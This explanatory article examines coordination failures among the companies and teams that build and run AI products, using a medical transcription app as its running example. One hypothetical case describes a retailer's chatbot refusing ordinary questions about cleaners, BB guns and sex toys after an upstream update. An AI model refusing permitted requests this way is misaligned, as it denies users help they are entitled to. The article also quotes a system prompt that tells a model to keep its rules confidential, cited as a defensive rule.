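# Coordination failures between the organizations and teams that build and run AI systems

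## Who builds and runs an AI product, and what passes between them

A coordination failure in building or running AI systems is a failure that some party could have prevented or caught but didn't, because knowledge, control and the duty to check lay with different parties. The parties can be separate companies or teams inside one company. Such failures matter because few AI products now come from a single organization. One firm supplies data, another trains a model on it, others rent out the computers, and another builds the application people use. A product's AI supply chain is the network of organizations and components that contribute to it. "Upstream" means closer to a component's origin, and "downstream" means closer to the product's user. A hand-off is a point where one party's output becomes another party's input.

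The arrangement is fairly new. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in early machine learning, one organization (often one researcher) collected the data, chose the model, trained it and tested it. Outside groups began to supply the data early on, first through open datasets such as ImageNet and later through paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk. Training also became divided between organizations once researchers learned to adapt existing models to new tasks instead of starting from nothing. After 2022, this became the usual approach with the arrival of general models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. A general model that others adapt or build on is called a base model. Hopkins and colleagues don't regard the fragmentation as harmful in itself, since it cuts costs and lets firms specialize.

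### One medical app and the companies behind it

Their example is an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One company pre-trains a large language model, and a second company, the app developer, adapts it with data from two unrelated hospitals. A working version would probably involve more than these four organizations. The app developer would rent machines from a cloud company to adapt the model. If it didn't want to run the adapted model itself, it would pay a hosting provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The developer might also hire an evaluation contractor to test the summaries before any hospital signed a contract. The app developer is also the application operator, the organization that offers a product built on a model.

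*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in such chains into six roles: infrastructure providers (chips, data centres, cloud services), data providers, model providers, intermediaries that offer services such as labelling or monitoring, user-facing companies, and users. The roles describe activities, so one company may hold several. Large cloud companies, for example, also train models and sell applications. The hospitals that supply data for the medical app could well be its first customers too.

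### From raw text to a running service

Each stage of the work leaves its mark on what the doctor finally sees.

A language model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the program predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The resulting model writes fluently but hasn't been trained for a particular task.

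Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For the medical app, that set might pair transcripts of visits with summaries that clinicians have approved. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model receives only the score, never a correct answer, so the result depends heavily on what the scoring rewards. Base-model developers usually run both kinds of training before release, so the app developer starts from a model whose behavior another company has already shaped.

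Serving means running the finished weights to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, but the host chooses the machines and software that run them, and those choices can affect the output. The harness surrounds the model and consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the application operator places ahead of each request), memory handling, tools and default settings. In the medical app, the harness might include an instruction to list medications separately and a tool for looking things up in the patient's record. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) insist in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a deployed system includes data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems as well as the model.

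### What crosses a hand-off and what stays behind

For the medical app, the traffic would look roughly as follows. Particular contracts may do better than the right-hand column.

| Hand-off | What crosses | What usually stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals to app developer | Recordings, transcripts, labels | How staff made the labels; known errors; which patients or accents are rare |
| Model developer to app developer | Weights, or access to the model over a network; general documentation | Details of the training data and methods; some known faults |
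| Cloud company to app developer | Computing time, storage | Changes to chips and system software |
| App developer to hosting provider | Fine-tuned weights, settings | What the app is for, and which errors could hurt a patient |
| Hosting provider to app developer | The model's answers, speed and usage figures | Changes to the serving software |
| Evaluation contractor to app developer | Test results for one version | Anything about versions that came later |
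| App developer to doctors | Summaries, instructions for use | The model version, the system prompt, most test results |
| Doctors to app developer | Complaints, corrections, usage logs | The context that a company further upstream would need to trace a fault |

The difference between weights and access in the second row matters because a developer that holds the weights can keep an old version running and examine it. A developer with only access sends requests to someone else's machines and can inspect little beyond the answers.

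In their study of the six roles, Hopkins and colleagues note that organizations often join these chains with little documentation or disclosure of what they depend on. Part of the reason is commercial. Cen (2025), in a talk also titled *AI Supply Chains*, reported that confidentiality clauses hide many of the relationships between companies, and that a company may describe the same deal differently in a press release and in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Even without secrecy, a supplier may not know who is two steps downstream, so it can't notify them.

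The same study of roles includes a hypothetical hospital case that shows the harm an unannounced update can do. A health-record platform connects a speech-to-text supplier with a different firm's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech-to-text supplier ships an update that improves its product overall but mishears a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter the patient records that the sepsis model reads, so its risk ratings become less accurate at some hospitals. Doctors respond more slowly to patients at high risk, and several hospitals let their contracts lapse. The sepsis firm may not know that the speech-to-text supplier exists. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. It is worrying mainly because a single well-meant update could cause this harm if nobody told the sepsis firm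 about it.

### One name, many versions

Companies that sell access to models distinguish snapshots from aliases. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that points to the newest snapshot, so the model behind it can change while the customer's code stays the same. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic recommended snapshots for products in use and aliases for development and testing. It also promised that snapshots with the same date were identical on every hosting platform.

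Model names can be misleading. According to newer documentation from Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that moves to the latest dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a single fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the company doesn't update. An engineer who assumes the newer name works like the older one would expect improvements that never arrive. The reverse mistake is worse, because the model behind a product can then change while its operator believes it is fixed.

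OpenAI also changes the models behind its services while keeping the services' names. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded an update to the model behind the name chat-latest. Its product for the general public is called ChatGPT whichever model it runs, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced the start of GPT-5.6 Sol's rollout there on 9 July 2026.

Providers also retire model versions. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would shut down two chat models on 10 August, 94 days later. The same page states that customers' fine-tuned models will remain available until OpenAI deprecates the base models under them. If the medical app's developer had fine-tuned a model through such a service, another company would decide when that model became unavailable, and the developer would then have to fine-tune and test a replacement.

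Even if the model snapshot stays the same, the operator can still change the product by editing the system prompt, adding a tool or switching hosts. An app that has used three snapshots, four system prompts and two hosts could have given doctors up to 24 different combinations under a single name, and the evaluation contractor may have tested only one of them.

### What it means for the product to be reliable

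A product is reliable in use when it consistently does what its makers led users to expect, over time and across the inputs users bring. In Pan and colleagues' engineering definition, people can depend on the system to do its job for a stated time under stated conditions, and evidence supports this. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions, and test results. For the medical app, someone has to specify whether a missing allergy counts as a failure, whether the claim covers noisy rooms and interpreters, and which version was tested. When a prompt, model or tool changes, Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again, because the old evidence may no longer hold.

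They also describe a failure in which every part seems to work. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The search finds a real document, the model reports its contents, and the technician follows instructions, so testing each part alone would probably miss the problem.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. They split reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions vary), predictability (stated confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limited harm when the agent fails). One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency,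 is the average of $(2p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of repeated runs in which the agent completes a given task.

Two agents can both succeed half the time but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, every $p$ is 1 or 0 and the average score is 1. A doctor could learn which tasks to give this agent. If the other completes each task in half of its runs, every $p$ is 0.5 and the average score is 0, and a doctor could never quite trust it.

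Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in agents' reliability. They did not test deliberate attacks or products run by several companies. But some of their robustness tests reorder the fields in a database's reply or rename a tool's parameters, changes much like those an application faces when a supplier revises its interface.

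### The chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues draw the supply chain as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$ to reason about who depends on whom. The nodes in $V$ are components, and each edge in $E$ is an arrow from a component to something that a developer made with it. In the medical app, $v_0$ is the base model, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two hospitals' datasets, and $v_3$ is the fine-tuned model. Arrows run from $v_0$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ to $v_3$, so those three are its parents. A component's ancestors are all the components from which a path of arrows leads to it. The text that the model developer used to pre-train $v_0$ is an ancestor of $v_3$ but not a parent, and the app developer may know almost nothing about it.

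The paper labels each node with the organization that owns it, so the graph can also show where a path crosses from one company to another. Hopkins and colleagues use the graph to define, among other things, how far up the chain a party can see.

A graph can contain cycles, paths that lead back to where they began. Suppose the app's summaries go into the hospitals' records, and the hospitals later supply those records for another round of fine-tuning. The app's errors would then return to it as training data. In the paper's example, a language model writes articles that its developer later scrapes to train the next version. Each component in a cycle is both upstream and downstream of the others, so the two terms no longer distinguish between them.

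The analysis covers only models and datasets and leaves computing for later work, so it omits the medical app's cloud company and hosting provider.

### How large the network is

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) drew a graph of organizations linked by computing, money and staff as well as models and data. They started with 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and Baidu, and searched Google for each one's partnerships, investments, licences and similar deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract pairs of organizations and the relation between them from the pages. The resulting dataset draws on over 13,000 documents and includes about 9,700 organizations. Stricter filtering, which includes dropping organizations with fewer than three entries, leaves 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links. A link that recurs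 in a later month is counted again.

Some of the links are indirect. In one entry, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so a hosting company is the intermediary between the developer and its user. In another, Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, prepares training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a labelling fault there could in principle affect four competitors at once.

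Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand against their sources. Forty-five were right on all the points they checked, one gave a planned deal instead of a completed one, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked. This suggests that the links in the map are mostly accurate, but it doesn't show how many are missing. The searches ran in English from a San Francisco location and couldn't reach private contracts, and about 80% of the links rest on a single document. The starting list is probably the most important limitation. Every search began with a large model developer, so coverage is densest around those companies and thins out with distance from them.

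The bias also affects the main findings. The most connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of established ties between companies, but this counts reported relationships, not money or volume of use, and the companies at the centre are largely those that the researchers searched for by name. Smaller parties are more likely to be left out. A map made this way would quite likely include the medical app's base-model developer and cloud company, and might include a hospital partnership if someone had issued a press release. It would probably miss the evaluation contractor, so the absence of a link is weak evidence that no dependency exists.

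## What makes a failure a coordination failure

Whether a failure of the medical app is a coordination failure depends on why nobody stopped it. The involvement of several organizations isn't enough, because several built the app and nearly any failure of it will involve more than one of them. To judge a failure, we can imagine a party with all of the real participants' power to change things, a clear duty to check, and everything the participants knew at the time or could have learned with ordinary effort. The failure was one of coordination if this party would probably have prevented it or caught it in time, and no real participant was in that position.

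If the app developer's own code cuts off the last line of long summaries, the developer could read, test and repair that code, so this is a faulty component. The sociologist Charles Perrow gives the example of a dam in *Normal Accidents* (1984). When part of the dam gives way, people can understand what happened, and a component has simply failed. But a faulty component can also lead to a coordination failure. If the evaluation contractor notices the missing lines but says nothing because its contract covers only medical vocabulary, the fault began in one company's code and survived because of how the companies had divided the checking. It therefore helps to ask separately how a fault arose and why it wasn't fixed.

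A doctor who was clearly told to check the app's summaries but signs them unread is misusing the app. The case looks different if the developer knew that summaries of long visits were unreliable but told only the hospital's purchasing office, and the warning never reached the doctor.

A fault that nobody could have found isn't a coordination failure when it first occurs, because pooling everyone's knowledge wouldn't have helped. For example, a particular accent, a cheap microphone and the name of a rare drug might combine to produce an error unlike anything in anyone's data. If one hospital reports the error and the developer never warns the other hospital, a repeat there is a coordination failure.

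When every part of a system works but the combination goes wrong, the failure may not be a coordination failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave off stray signals as they unfolded. The software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, as its engineers intended, and shut the engines down too early, so the spacecraft was lost. The legs and the software both performed correctly. To call the loss a coordination failure, one would still need to know who could have measured the stray signals and whether those people knew what the software would do with them, because one engineer with both facts could also have overlooked the conflict.

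A further difficulty is that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, as *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out in its analysis of an aviation example. Every coordination failure would then be a component failure. Most such cases can be settled by checking whether anyone was responsible for the interface. If someone was, a broken interface is that party's fault. Otherwise, the failure is still one of coordination, even if the interface is called a component.

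### Four properties of a chain

The test above applies to one failure at a time. Hopkins and colleagues describe the chain itself and formalize four properties of their graph that help explain why faults get through. They write $h_v$ for the operation that produces component $v$ from its parents. In the medical app, $v_3 = h_{v_3}(v_0, v_1, v_2)$, meaning the developer makes the fine-tuned model from the base model and the two hospitals' datasets.

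Most AI components can't be joined and then taken apart unchanged, as Lego bricks can. Fine-tuning shifts the base model's weights, and the developer can't easily say afterwards which part of the result came from which hospital. Hopkins and colleagues call this non-modularity. Let $S$ be the set of operations that produced $v$ and its ancestors. Non-modularity exists when a different set, $S' \neq S$, would have given $v$ the same behaviour. Suppose the app leaves out allergies. The base model may have seen few clinical notes in pre-training, or clinicians at one hospital may have left allergies out of the summaries they approved because they record them elsewhere. Either history could produce the same behaviour, so the developer can't tell from the behaviour alone which supplier to call.

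Taken literally, the definition is fairly easy to satisfy. A chain that doubles a number and then halves it behaves just like one that leaves the number alone, but anyone who can inspect the steps can tell them apart. In practice, problems start when the steps are hidden as well.

Suppose the owner of $v$ knows its ancestors up to $m$ steps back, and the arrows between them. Interactions between ancestors more than $m$ steps back are then hidden from the owner. With $m = 1$, the app developer knows the base model and the two datasets but nothing behind them. Suppose one hospital added transcripts from a public collection to its dataset, and the base model's developer had scraped the same collection for pre-training. The fine-tuned model may do unusually well on those transcripts because the base model was already trained on them. If the app developer's test set includes some of them, the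 app will look more accurate than it is.

Control is dispersed when an upstream change has effects that no downstream change can undo. Let $\mathcal{A}_m$ be the ancestors of component $v$ within $m$ steps, and let $\mathcal{H}_v$ be the set of operations open to the owner of $v$. Control at $v$ is $m$-dispersed if the operations behind the components in $\mathcal{A}_m$ can change in a way that leaves no $h'_v$ in $\mathcal{H}_v$ that restores the old behaviour. For example, suppose the app developer has only network access to the base model, and an update makes the model write two similar drug names the same way. The developer cannot separate the two drugs again by processing the answers alone.

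Hopkins and colleagues also ran an experiment on how much upstream choices limit people downstream. They trained image models to tell land birds from water birds, and penalized some base models for treating pictures with land and water backgrounds differently. They then fine-tuned each model for the same task with penalties of varying strength, training over 10,000 models in total. The stronger the upstream penalty, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the downstream models could reach. The type of penalty used upstream also mattered more than the type used downstream. Fine-tuning could undo the upstream constraint, but it made the models worse in other ways.

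The researchers used small models and fine-tuned only the final layer, so $\mathcal{H}_v$ was narrow. A developer who could retrain every weight might have recovered more. The developer's options also matter for the medical app. A developer who holds the old weights can refuse an update, while one who can only edit a system prompt has far fewer ways to recover from one.

The last property is cycles. For example, the app's summaries can enter the hospitals' records and return to the app as training data. A developer that sees only one step back knows which dataset it used but may not know that the dataset contains its own summaries. It can then mistake an omission in those summaries for evidence of how doctors write. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that many inputs from outside the cycle might weaken the feedback. Notes that doctors wrote without the app would be one such input.

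### Four hard cases

All of these cases are invented, and they are here to find out where the definition gives way.

An update can improve a model on average and still break one app. In their study of the six roles, Hopkins and colleagues imagine a retailer whose customer-service chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaners, BB guns or sex toys because the upstream model's safety mechanisms rule those topics out. Suppose the mechanisms arrive in an update. The retailer can't change the model, and the model developer, which can, has never seen the retailer's catalogue. If the update came without notice, this is a coordination failure. If the developer announced it and kept the old version available for comparison, the chatbot's operator could have caught the problem, and the failure is mostly its own. The developer may also have known that some shops would suffer and decided that the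 gain in safety was worth it. In that case the two companies wanted different things, and better communication wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome.

Two teams in one company can fail in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues, in their paper on the graph, expect less trouble here because teams under one owner can fix a problem internally without the barriers that separate companies. They also acknowledge that divisions within an organization can have a good deal of autonomy. A shared manager can order a repair once somebody has found the fault, but that doesn't help the speech team learn that the summary team depends on a particular spelling of drug names. So two teams count as separate parties whenever knowledge, control or the duty to check is actually split between them. If one employee forgets to run a test, that isn't a coordination failure just because the company has departments.

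Suppose an attacker slips altered transcripts into a hospital's dataset. The hospital assumes that the app developer screens incoming data, and the developer assumes that the hospital checks data before sending it. Although the attacker caused the harm, this is still a coordination failure if a routine check would have found the altered transcripts, because each organization left that check to the other. The definition doesn't fit if the alterations would have defeated every known check.

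Relying on someone else's check can also let more errors through. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of altered records let only 1% past both. If each party skips its own check because it trusts the other's, every altered record gets through. Similarly, according to Dulac and colleagues, the decision to launch the space shuttle before the Challenger accident rested partly on trust in a backup O-ring (a sealing ring), but the main ring's failure caused the backup to fail too.

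A flaw that everyone knew about and accepted usually doesn't count as a coordination failure. Such flaws were common on the shuttle. Dulac and colleagues report that it had over 4,000 critical components and that more than 3,000 waivers were in force at any time, each permitting flight with an unresolved potential problem. People may have judged those risks badly, but they knew about the flaws.

The medical app is a less clear case. Everyone knows that its summaries get worse when an interpreter is in the room. The developer accepts this because it believes the hospitals won't use the app for such visits, and the hospitals accept it because they believe the developer has added a warning. Both beliefs are wrong. This is still a coordination failure, because the imaginary party with everyone's knowledge would have seen that no safeguard existed.

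### Does dividing the work lower reliability?

Perrow developed his view of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He called a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily follow, and tightly coupled when a change in one part reaches the others quickly, with little slack in which to step in. He thought that systems with both properties would have accidents that nobody could foresee or prevent, and he called these accidents normal. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, explains that by "normal" he meant inevitable, not necessarily frequent.

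Perrow wrote about technologies such as nuclear plants, and who owned the parts wasn't his main concern. His ideas still supply much of the case against dividing AI work, which has three premises:

1. Faults in AI products arise from interactions between parts.
2. No party sees all the interactions.
3. No party has both the means and the reason to test the whole.

The conclusion is that divided work lets more faults through and so makes products less reliable.

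Good evidence supports the idea that interactions matter. Dulac and colleagues describe an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident in which different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation. None of them knew how their decisions affected the others', though each decision may have been reasonable in its own context. But many faults are within a single component, and a specialist may well make a better component than a generalist would. Hopkins and colleagues, in their paper on the graph, count specialization among the signs of a healthy industry.

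If makers introduce $f$ faults and catch a share $c$ of them, $f(1-c)$ reach users. Suppose one company doing everything introduces 100 faults and catches 80%, so 20 get through. A chain of specialists that introduces 40 and catches only 60% lets 16 through. These made-up figures show that worse checking doesn't by itself mean a worse product. The argument works only if interactions cause enough faults to outweigh what specialists gain on the parts, which is an empirical question.

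The evidence for the second premise from AI supply chains is fairly strong. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe production, deployment and use as split between parties that depend on one another's actions. These parties may not know of one another and may never have decided to work together towards the result. A single large company is an imperfect alternative for comparison, because it might not see every interaction either.

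Another objection is that many customers together notice more faults than one in-house team does. Suppose each of $n$ customers has an independent chance $q$ of noticing and reporting a fault within a week. The chance that at least one does so is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.01$ and 500 customers, this is over 99%. If the fault affects only one customer's app, it is 1%. Shared use is therefore good at exposing faults that affect many customers, provided that their reports reach somebody who can act on them, but it does little for the retailer whose chatbot stopped answering questions about BB guns.

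The third premise is weaker than it looks. An application operator can often test the finished product from the outside without knowing how anyone made the parts. It has some reason to do so because its customers complain to it, but that reason may be weak where the harm falls on someone else. Each test also covers only the combination of parts in use that day, and the operator may be unable to keep testing. A failed test may reveal a fault that only an upstream company can repair.

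### Organizations that stay reliable

Researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organizations answered Perrow's pessimism. They looked at aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, all of which do dangerous work with few disasters. Dulac and colleagues list four traits from this research: agreement on both safety and performance as goals, a culture of reliability that combines central command with local initiative, learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive use of backups. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, so whoever sees the danger has the knowledge, the control and the duty to act, although thousands of people share the work.

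Dulac and colleagues doubt that this carries over to complex technology. They argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are safe largely because they are loosely coupled. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit what happens when an aircraft moves between sectors, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The sailor's decision is also simple, because stopping is the safe choice. And the high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about their work, whereas nobody has that much technical knowledge of a large language model.

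They criticize Perrow just as strongly. He rightly warned that backups can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. But engineers can also simplify a system or add slack to it, and they can put lifeboats on a ship without foreseeing every way it could sink. This view seems more useful for AI supply chains, where coupling is partly a choice. For example, an app developer who calls a snapshot instead of an alias has time to test a new model before adopting it, even though the model is just as hard to understand.

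The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the argument comes from industries that governments broke up. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, De Bruijne and van Eeten (2007) studied California's electricity grid operator and KPN Mobile, a Dutch telephone company, after privatization and competition had split the work among many firms. They say both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research predicted that service would become less reliable, but in these two cases it stayed about as reliable as before.

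During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, the grid operator declared its most severe emergency on 125 days, with only 1.5% of operating reserves left. Rolling blackouts occurred on eight days and lasted 27 hours in total. The power cut off would have supplied the state's homes for no more than an hour. KPN Mobile's customer numbers grew sevenfold from 1996 to 2001, while incidents affecting customers rose by 50% and the share of completed calls increased.

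De Bruijne and van Eeten don't claim that fragmentation was harmless. They put the crisis's total cost to society at 60 to 70 billion dollars, and overloaded lines and rule violations showed that the Californian grid was running closer to failure. They also don't treat evidence from two organizations as conclusive. These organizations coped partly by gradually redefining what counted as reliable, which makes it harder to compare their reliability with earlier years. Even so, it is hard to maintain that divided work must lower the reliability users experience. It can instead use up the margin for error and leave people downstream to compensate.

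Control-room staff made up for much of it at the last minute by improvising, drawing on experience and making informal deals with other companies. De Bruijne and van Eeten found that firms accepted shared responsibility for the service only when a breakdown was close. Staff can only step in this way if they see trouble coming. Grid operators can watch their reserves shrink, but a summary that omits an allergy looks much like any other, so the companies behind the medical app might have no reason to act together until a patient had already received the wrong drug.

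## What each party can know and has reason to check

Somebody will catch an omission like the missing allergy only if they know enough to suspect it and gain enough from finding it to make the search worthwhile. In the medical app, one party may have the knowledge and another the incentive. The base model's developer may know that its model sometimes drops items from long lists, but not that hospitals rely on it for allergies. The doctor knows how much an allergy matters but may never have heard of the base model.

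### How far a party can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a party can't see. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with. Past that, it may not know who takes part or where the data goes. Hopkins and colleagues similarly use a number $m$ for how many steps back an owner knows about, but the accountability horizon applies downstream as well.

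The medical app's developer knows the two hospitals. If it asks, it may learn that one of them pays a contractor to type up its recordings, but it is unlikely to learn where the contractor got its list of drug names. The base model's developer sees a customer account and a stream of requests, and probably can't tell which hospitals the requests come from.

The participants can also change from one request to the next. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, when a service detects a face in a video, it sends the image to another company's recognition service, which has its own suppliers. If the video contains no face, the second company is not involved.

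Knowing that another company is involved doesn't help much without knowing what it did. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a risk assessment needs facts about how a model was built and where people use it. The model's provider often doesn't know how it is used, and customers often don't know how it was trained and tested. They conclude that this limited view makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible".

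"Impossible" seems too strong for many ordinary faults, because an app developer can still test the finished summaries. The developer's main difficulty is knowing which faults to look for. Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how companies buy and sell these services, and they don't measure how often a risk assessment has failed for lack of information.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of knowledge from a lawyer's point of view. Developers know the limits of their models and some of the ways they fail. The firms that adapt those models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable, but they work closer to where harm occurs. Users know best what they will do with the system and how a failure would affect them.

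Reed and colleagues give three reasons a risk stays hidden from the user. A supplier may conceal it, probably to protect commercial secrets. The supplier may not know it has created one. Or the risk may come from a combination of several suppliers' technologies and appear only once people use the system.

More openness would help when one party is withholding information, but not when nobody has noticed the risk. Suppose the app omits a patient's allergies when a visit is long and the clinician uses abbreviations private to one hospital. The base model's developer could publish everything it knows without warning anyone of this. The app developer has the assembled product and could test for the problem, but only the hospital's staff know about the abbreviations, and they may not realize that the length of the visit matters.

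### Several organizations write one prompt

Each party can know very little about what the others contribute, even when all their contributions end up in the same piece of text. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how system prompts are built in layers. The model's developer writes the foundation, which takes precedence over the rest. The application operator adds its own instructions, and other developers in between may add more. Each of them typically sees only its own layer, and the user sees none.

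Asking the model to reveal its full prompt isn't a reliable way to find out what the prompt says. For example, Microsoft suggested a system prompt to Azure OpenAI Service customers that told the model to decline such requests because its rules were "confidential and permanent".

In the medical app, instructions from two firms could each be sensible but together cause an error that neither firm would find by rereading its own prompt. Suppose the app developer tells the model to keep summaries to one page, and a firm that connects the app to a hospital's records tells it to leave out anything already in the record. Both instructions save doctors time. But if a patient corrects an old allergy entry during the visit, the model may treat the allergy as already recorded and leave out the correction.

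Neumann and colleagues tested how much a hidden line of this sort can matter. They told 2024 versions of six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which of 50 demographic groups the user belonged to, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. They then asked for 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative the descriptions were. For each described group, they took the gap between the most and least negative scores across user groups, then averaged these gaps.

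For five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini, at −0.003. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help maintain economic inequality. When the user's own message included the same information, it described them neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

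A second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. When the prompts named the group outright, five of the six models (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku) moved further from their usual rankings if the name was in the system prompt.

The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Some of the difference probably comes from that extra instruction and not from where the identity was stated. The researchers also couldn't see or change the model developers' own prompts, so they didn't test what happens when two layers of prompts conflict. Still, the cause hardly matters to a company that relies on someone else's test results, because a few words that the user couldn't see changed the output, and a test without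 them would have missed that.

### What happens to an explanation on its way down

Companies could try to make up for their limited view of the supply chain by passing information about their models down it. Hopkins and colleagues worked out what happens to numerical explanations of a model's output when companies pass them on this way. In their example, an employer uses a hiring tool that relies on outside services to process applicants' documents. The employer has to explain an applicant's score but can examine only its own model.

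The explanation is a list of how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Companies estimate these numbers by feeding a model many slightly altered inputs and fitting a straight-line approximation to the results, so the numbers always contain some error. LIME is one popular method. Each company then applies the chain rule, multiplying its own estimate by the explanation it received from upstream. If an outside rating rises by 2 for each year of an applicant's experience, and the hiring score rises by 3 for each point of that rating, a year of experience adds 6 to the score. If both estimates are 10% too high, the result is 7.26, which is 21% too high.

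The theorem covers a straight chain of $d$ parties, numbered from 1 (the employer) to $d$ (the company furthest upstream). Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the expected squared error in party $i$'s explanation. Then

$$\varepsilon_1 \le C_3^{\,d-1}\,\varepsilon_d + C_4\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1} C_3^{\,\tau-1}.$$

$C_3$ grows with how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and with the noise in the estimates. $C_4$ grows with that noise and with the size of the true explanations. With $C_3 = 2$ and four parties, the bound multiplies the upstream error by $2^3 = 8$ and adds $(1+2+4)\,C_4 = 7C_4$. Since these are squared errors, a factor of 8 means a typical error about 2.8 times as large, before adding $7C_4$.

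The bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if $C_3$ is above 1. If every model damps its inputs enough to make $C_3 = 0.5$, the same chain divides the upstream error by 8 and adds $1.75\,C_4$. Hopkins and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, meaning that some chains reach it. In one such chain, the models pass their inputs on unchanged. The true explanation there is trivial, and any noise makes $C_3$ greater than 1.

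The error in this simple chain grows faster when the estimates are rougher. With 12 inputs, $C_3$ reaches 2 only if the typical error in each number is about 0.29, which is a poor estimate when the true numbers are all 0 or 1. With a typical error of 0.1, $C_3$ is 1.12, and the squared error from the top of the chain grows by about 40% over four parties. In that case, most of the final error is noise that later parties added. So the theorem gives good reason to worry about long chains of rough estimates, but less about short chains of careful ones.

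It also assumes that the errors average to zero and that each party's error is independent of everything upstream. Two companies that use the same faulty tool would not have independent errors, and their errors could build up faster.

Hopkins and colleagues then ran a simulation with branching chains, in which a model can have several parents. They varied the number of parents and levels, and made the models further upstream larger. Each of the 50 trials compared two explanations for 100 inputs, one from probing the whole chain at once and the other from multiplying the separate explanations together.

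The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains became longer or wider. The squared error also rose for the median input and for the inputs with the largest errors, though it seemed to fall very slightly for those with the smallest. The researchers then measured how far a rejected applicant would have to move in the direction an explanation suggests before the decision changed. The distance was consistently longer with the combined explanation, so an applicant who followed it would waste effort on the wrong improvements.

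These models were small three-layer networks, and the data was synthetic. The researchers acknowledge that the training wasn't necessarily realistic, but say this doesn't affect their comparison, which they could have run even on untrained networks. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it also means the simulation can't show how large the error would be in a real hiring tool. The explanation used as the standard was itself an estimate from 50 or 100 altered inputs, so part of the disagreement comes from noise in both explanations.

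Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the result is a reason to be careful with any information that passes along a chain. This is plausible for estimates that each party has to rework, but ten companies can copy a version number or a list of known faults without adding any error.

The employer could also avoid the problem by probing the whole chain itself. But a single explanation often takes hundreds or thousands of requests to the upstream models. Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies won't pay for this unless they have to, so the horizon depends partly on price.

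### What practitioners reported

Interviews from before the current generation of models show that information was also lost between people who worked fairly close together. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews conducted between May and July 2020 with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. All worked on AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention.

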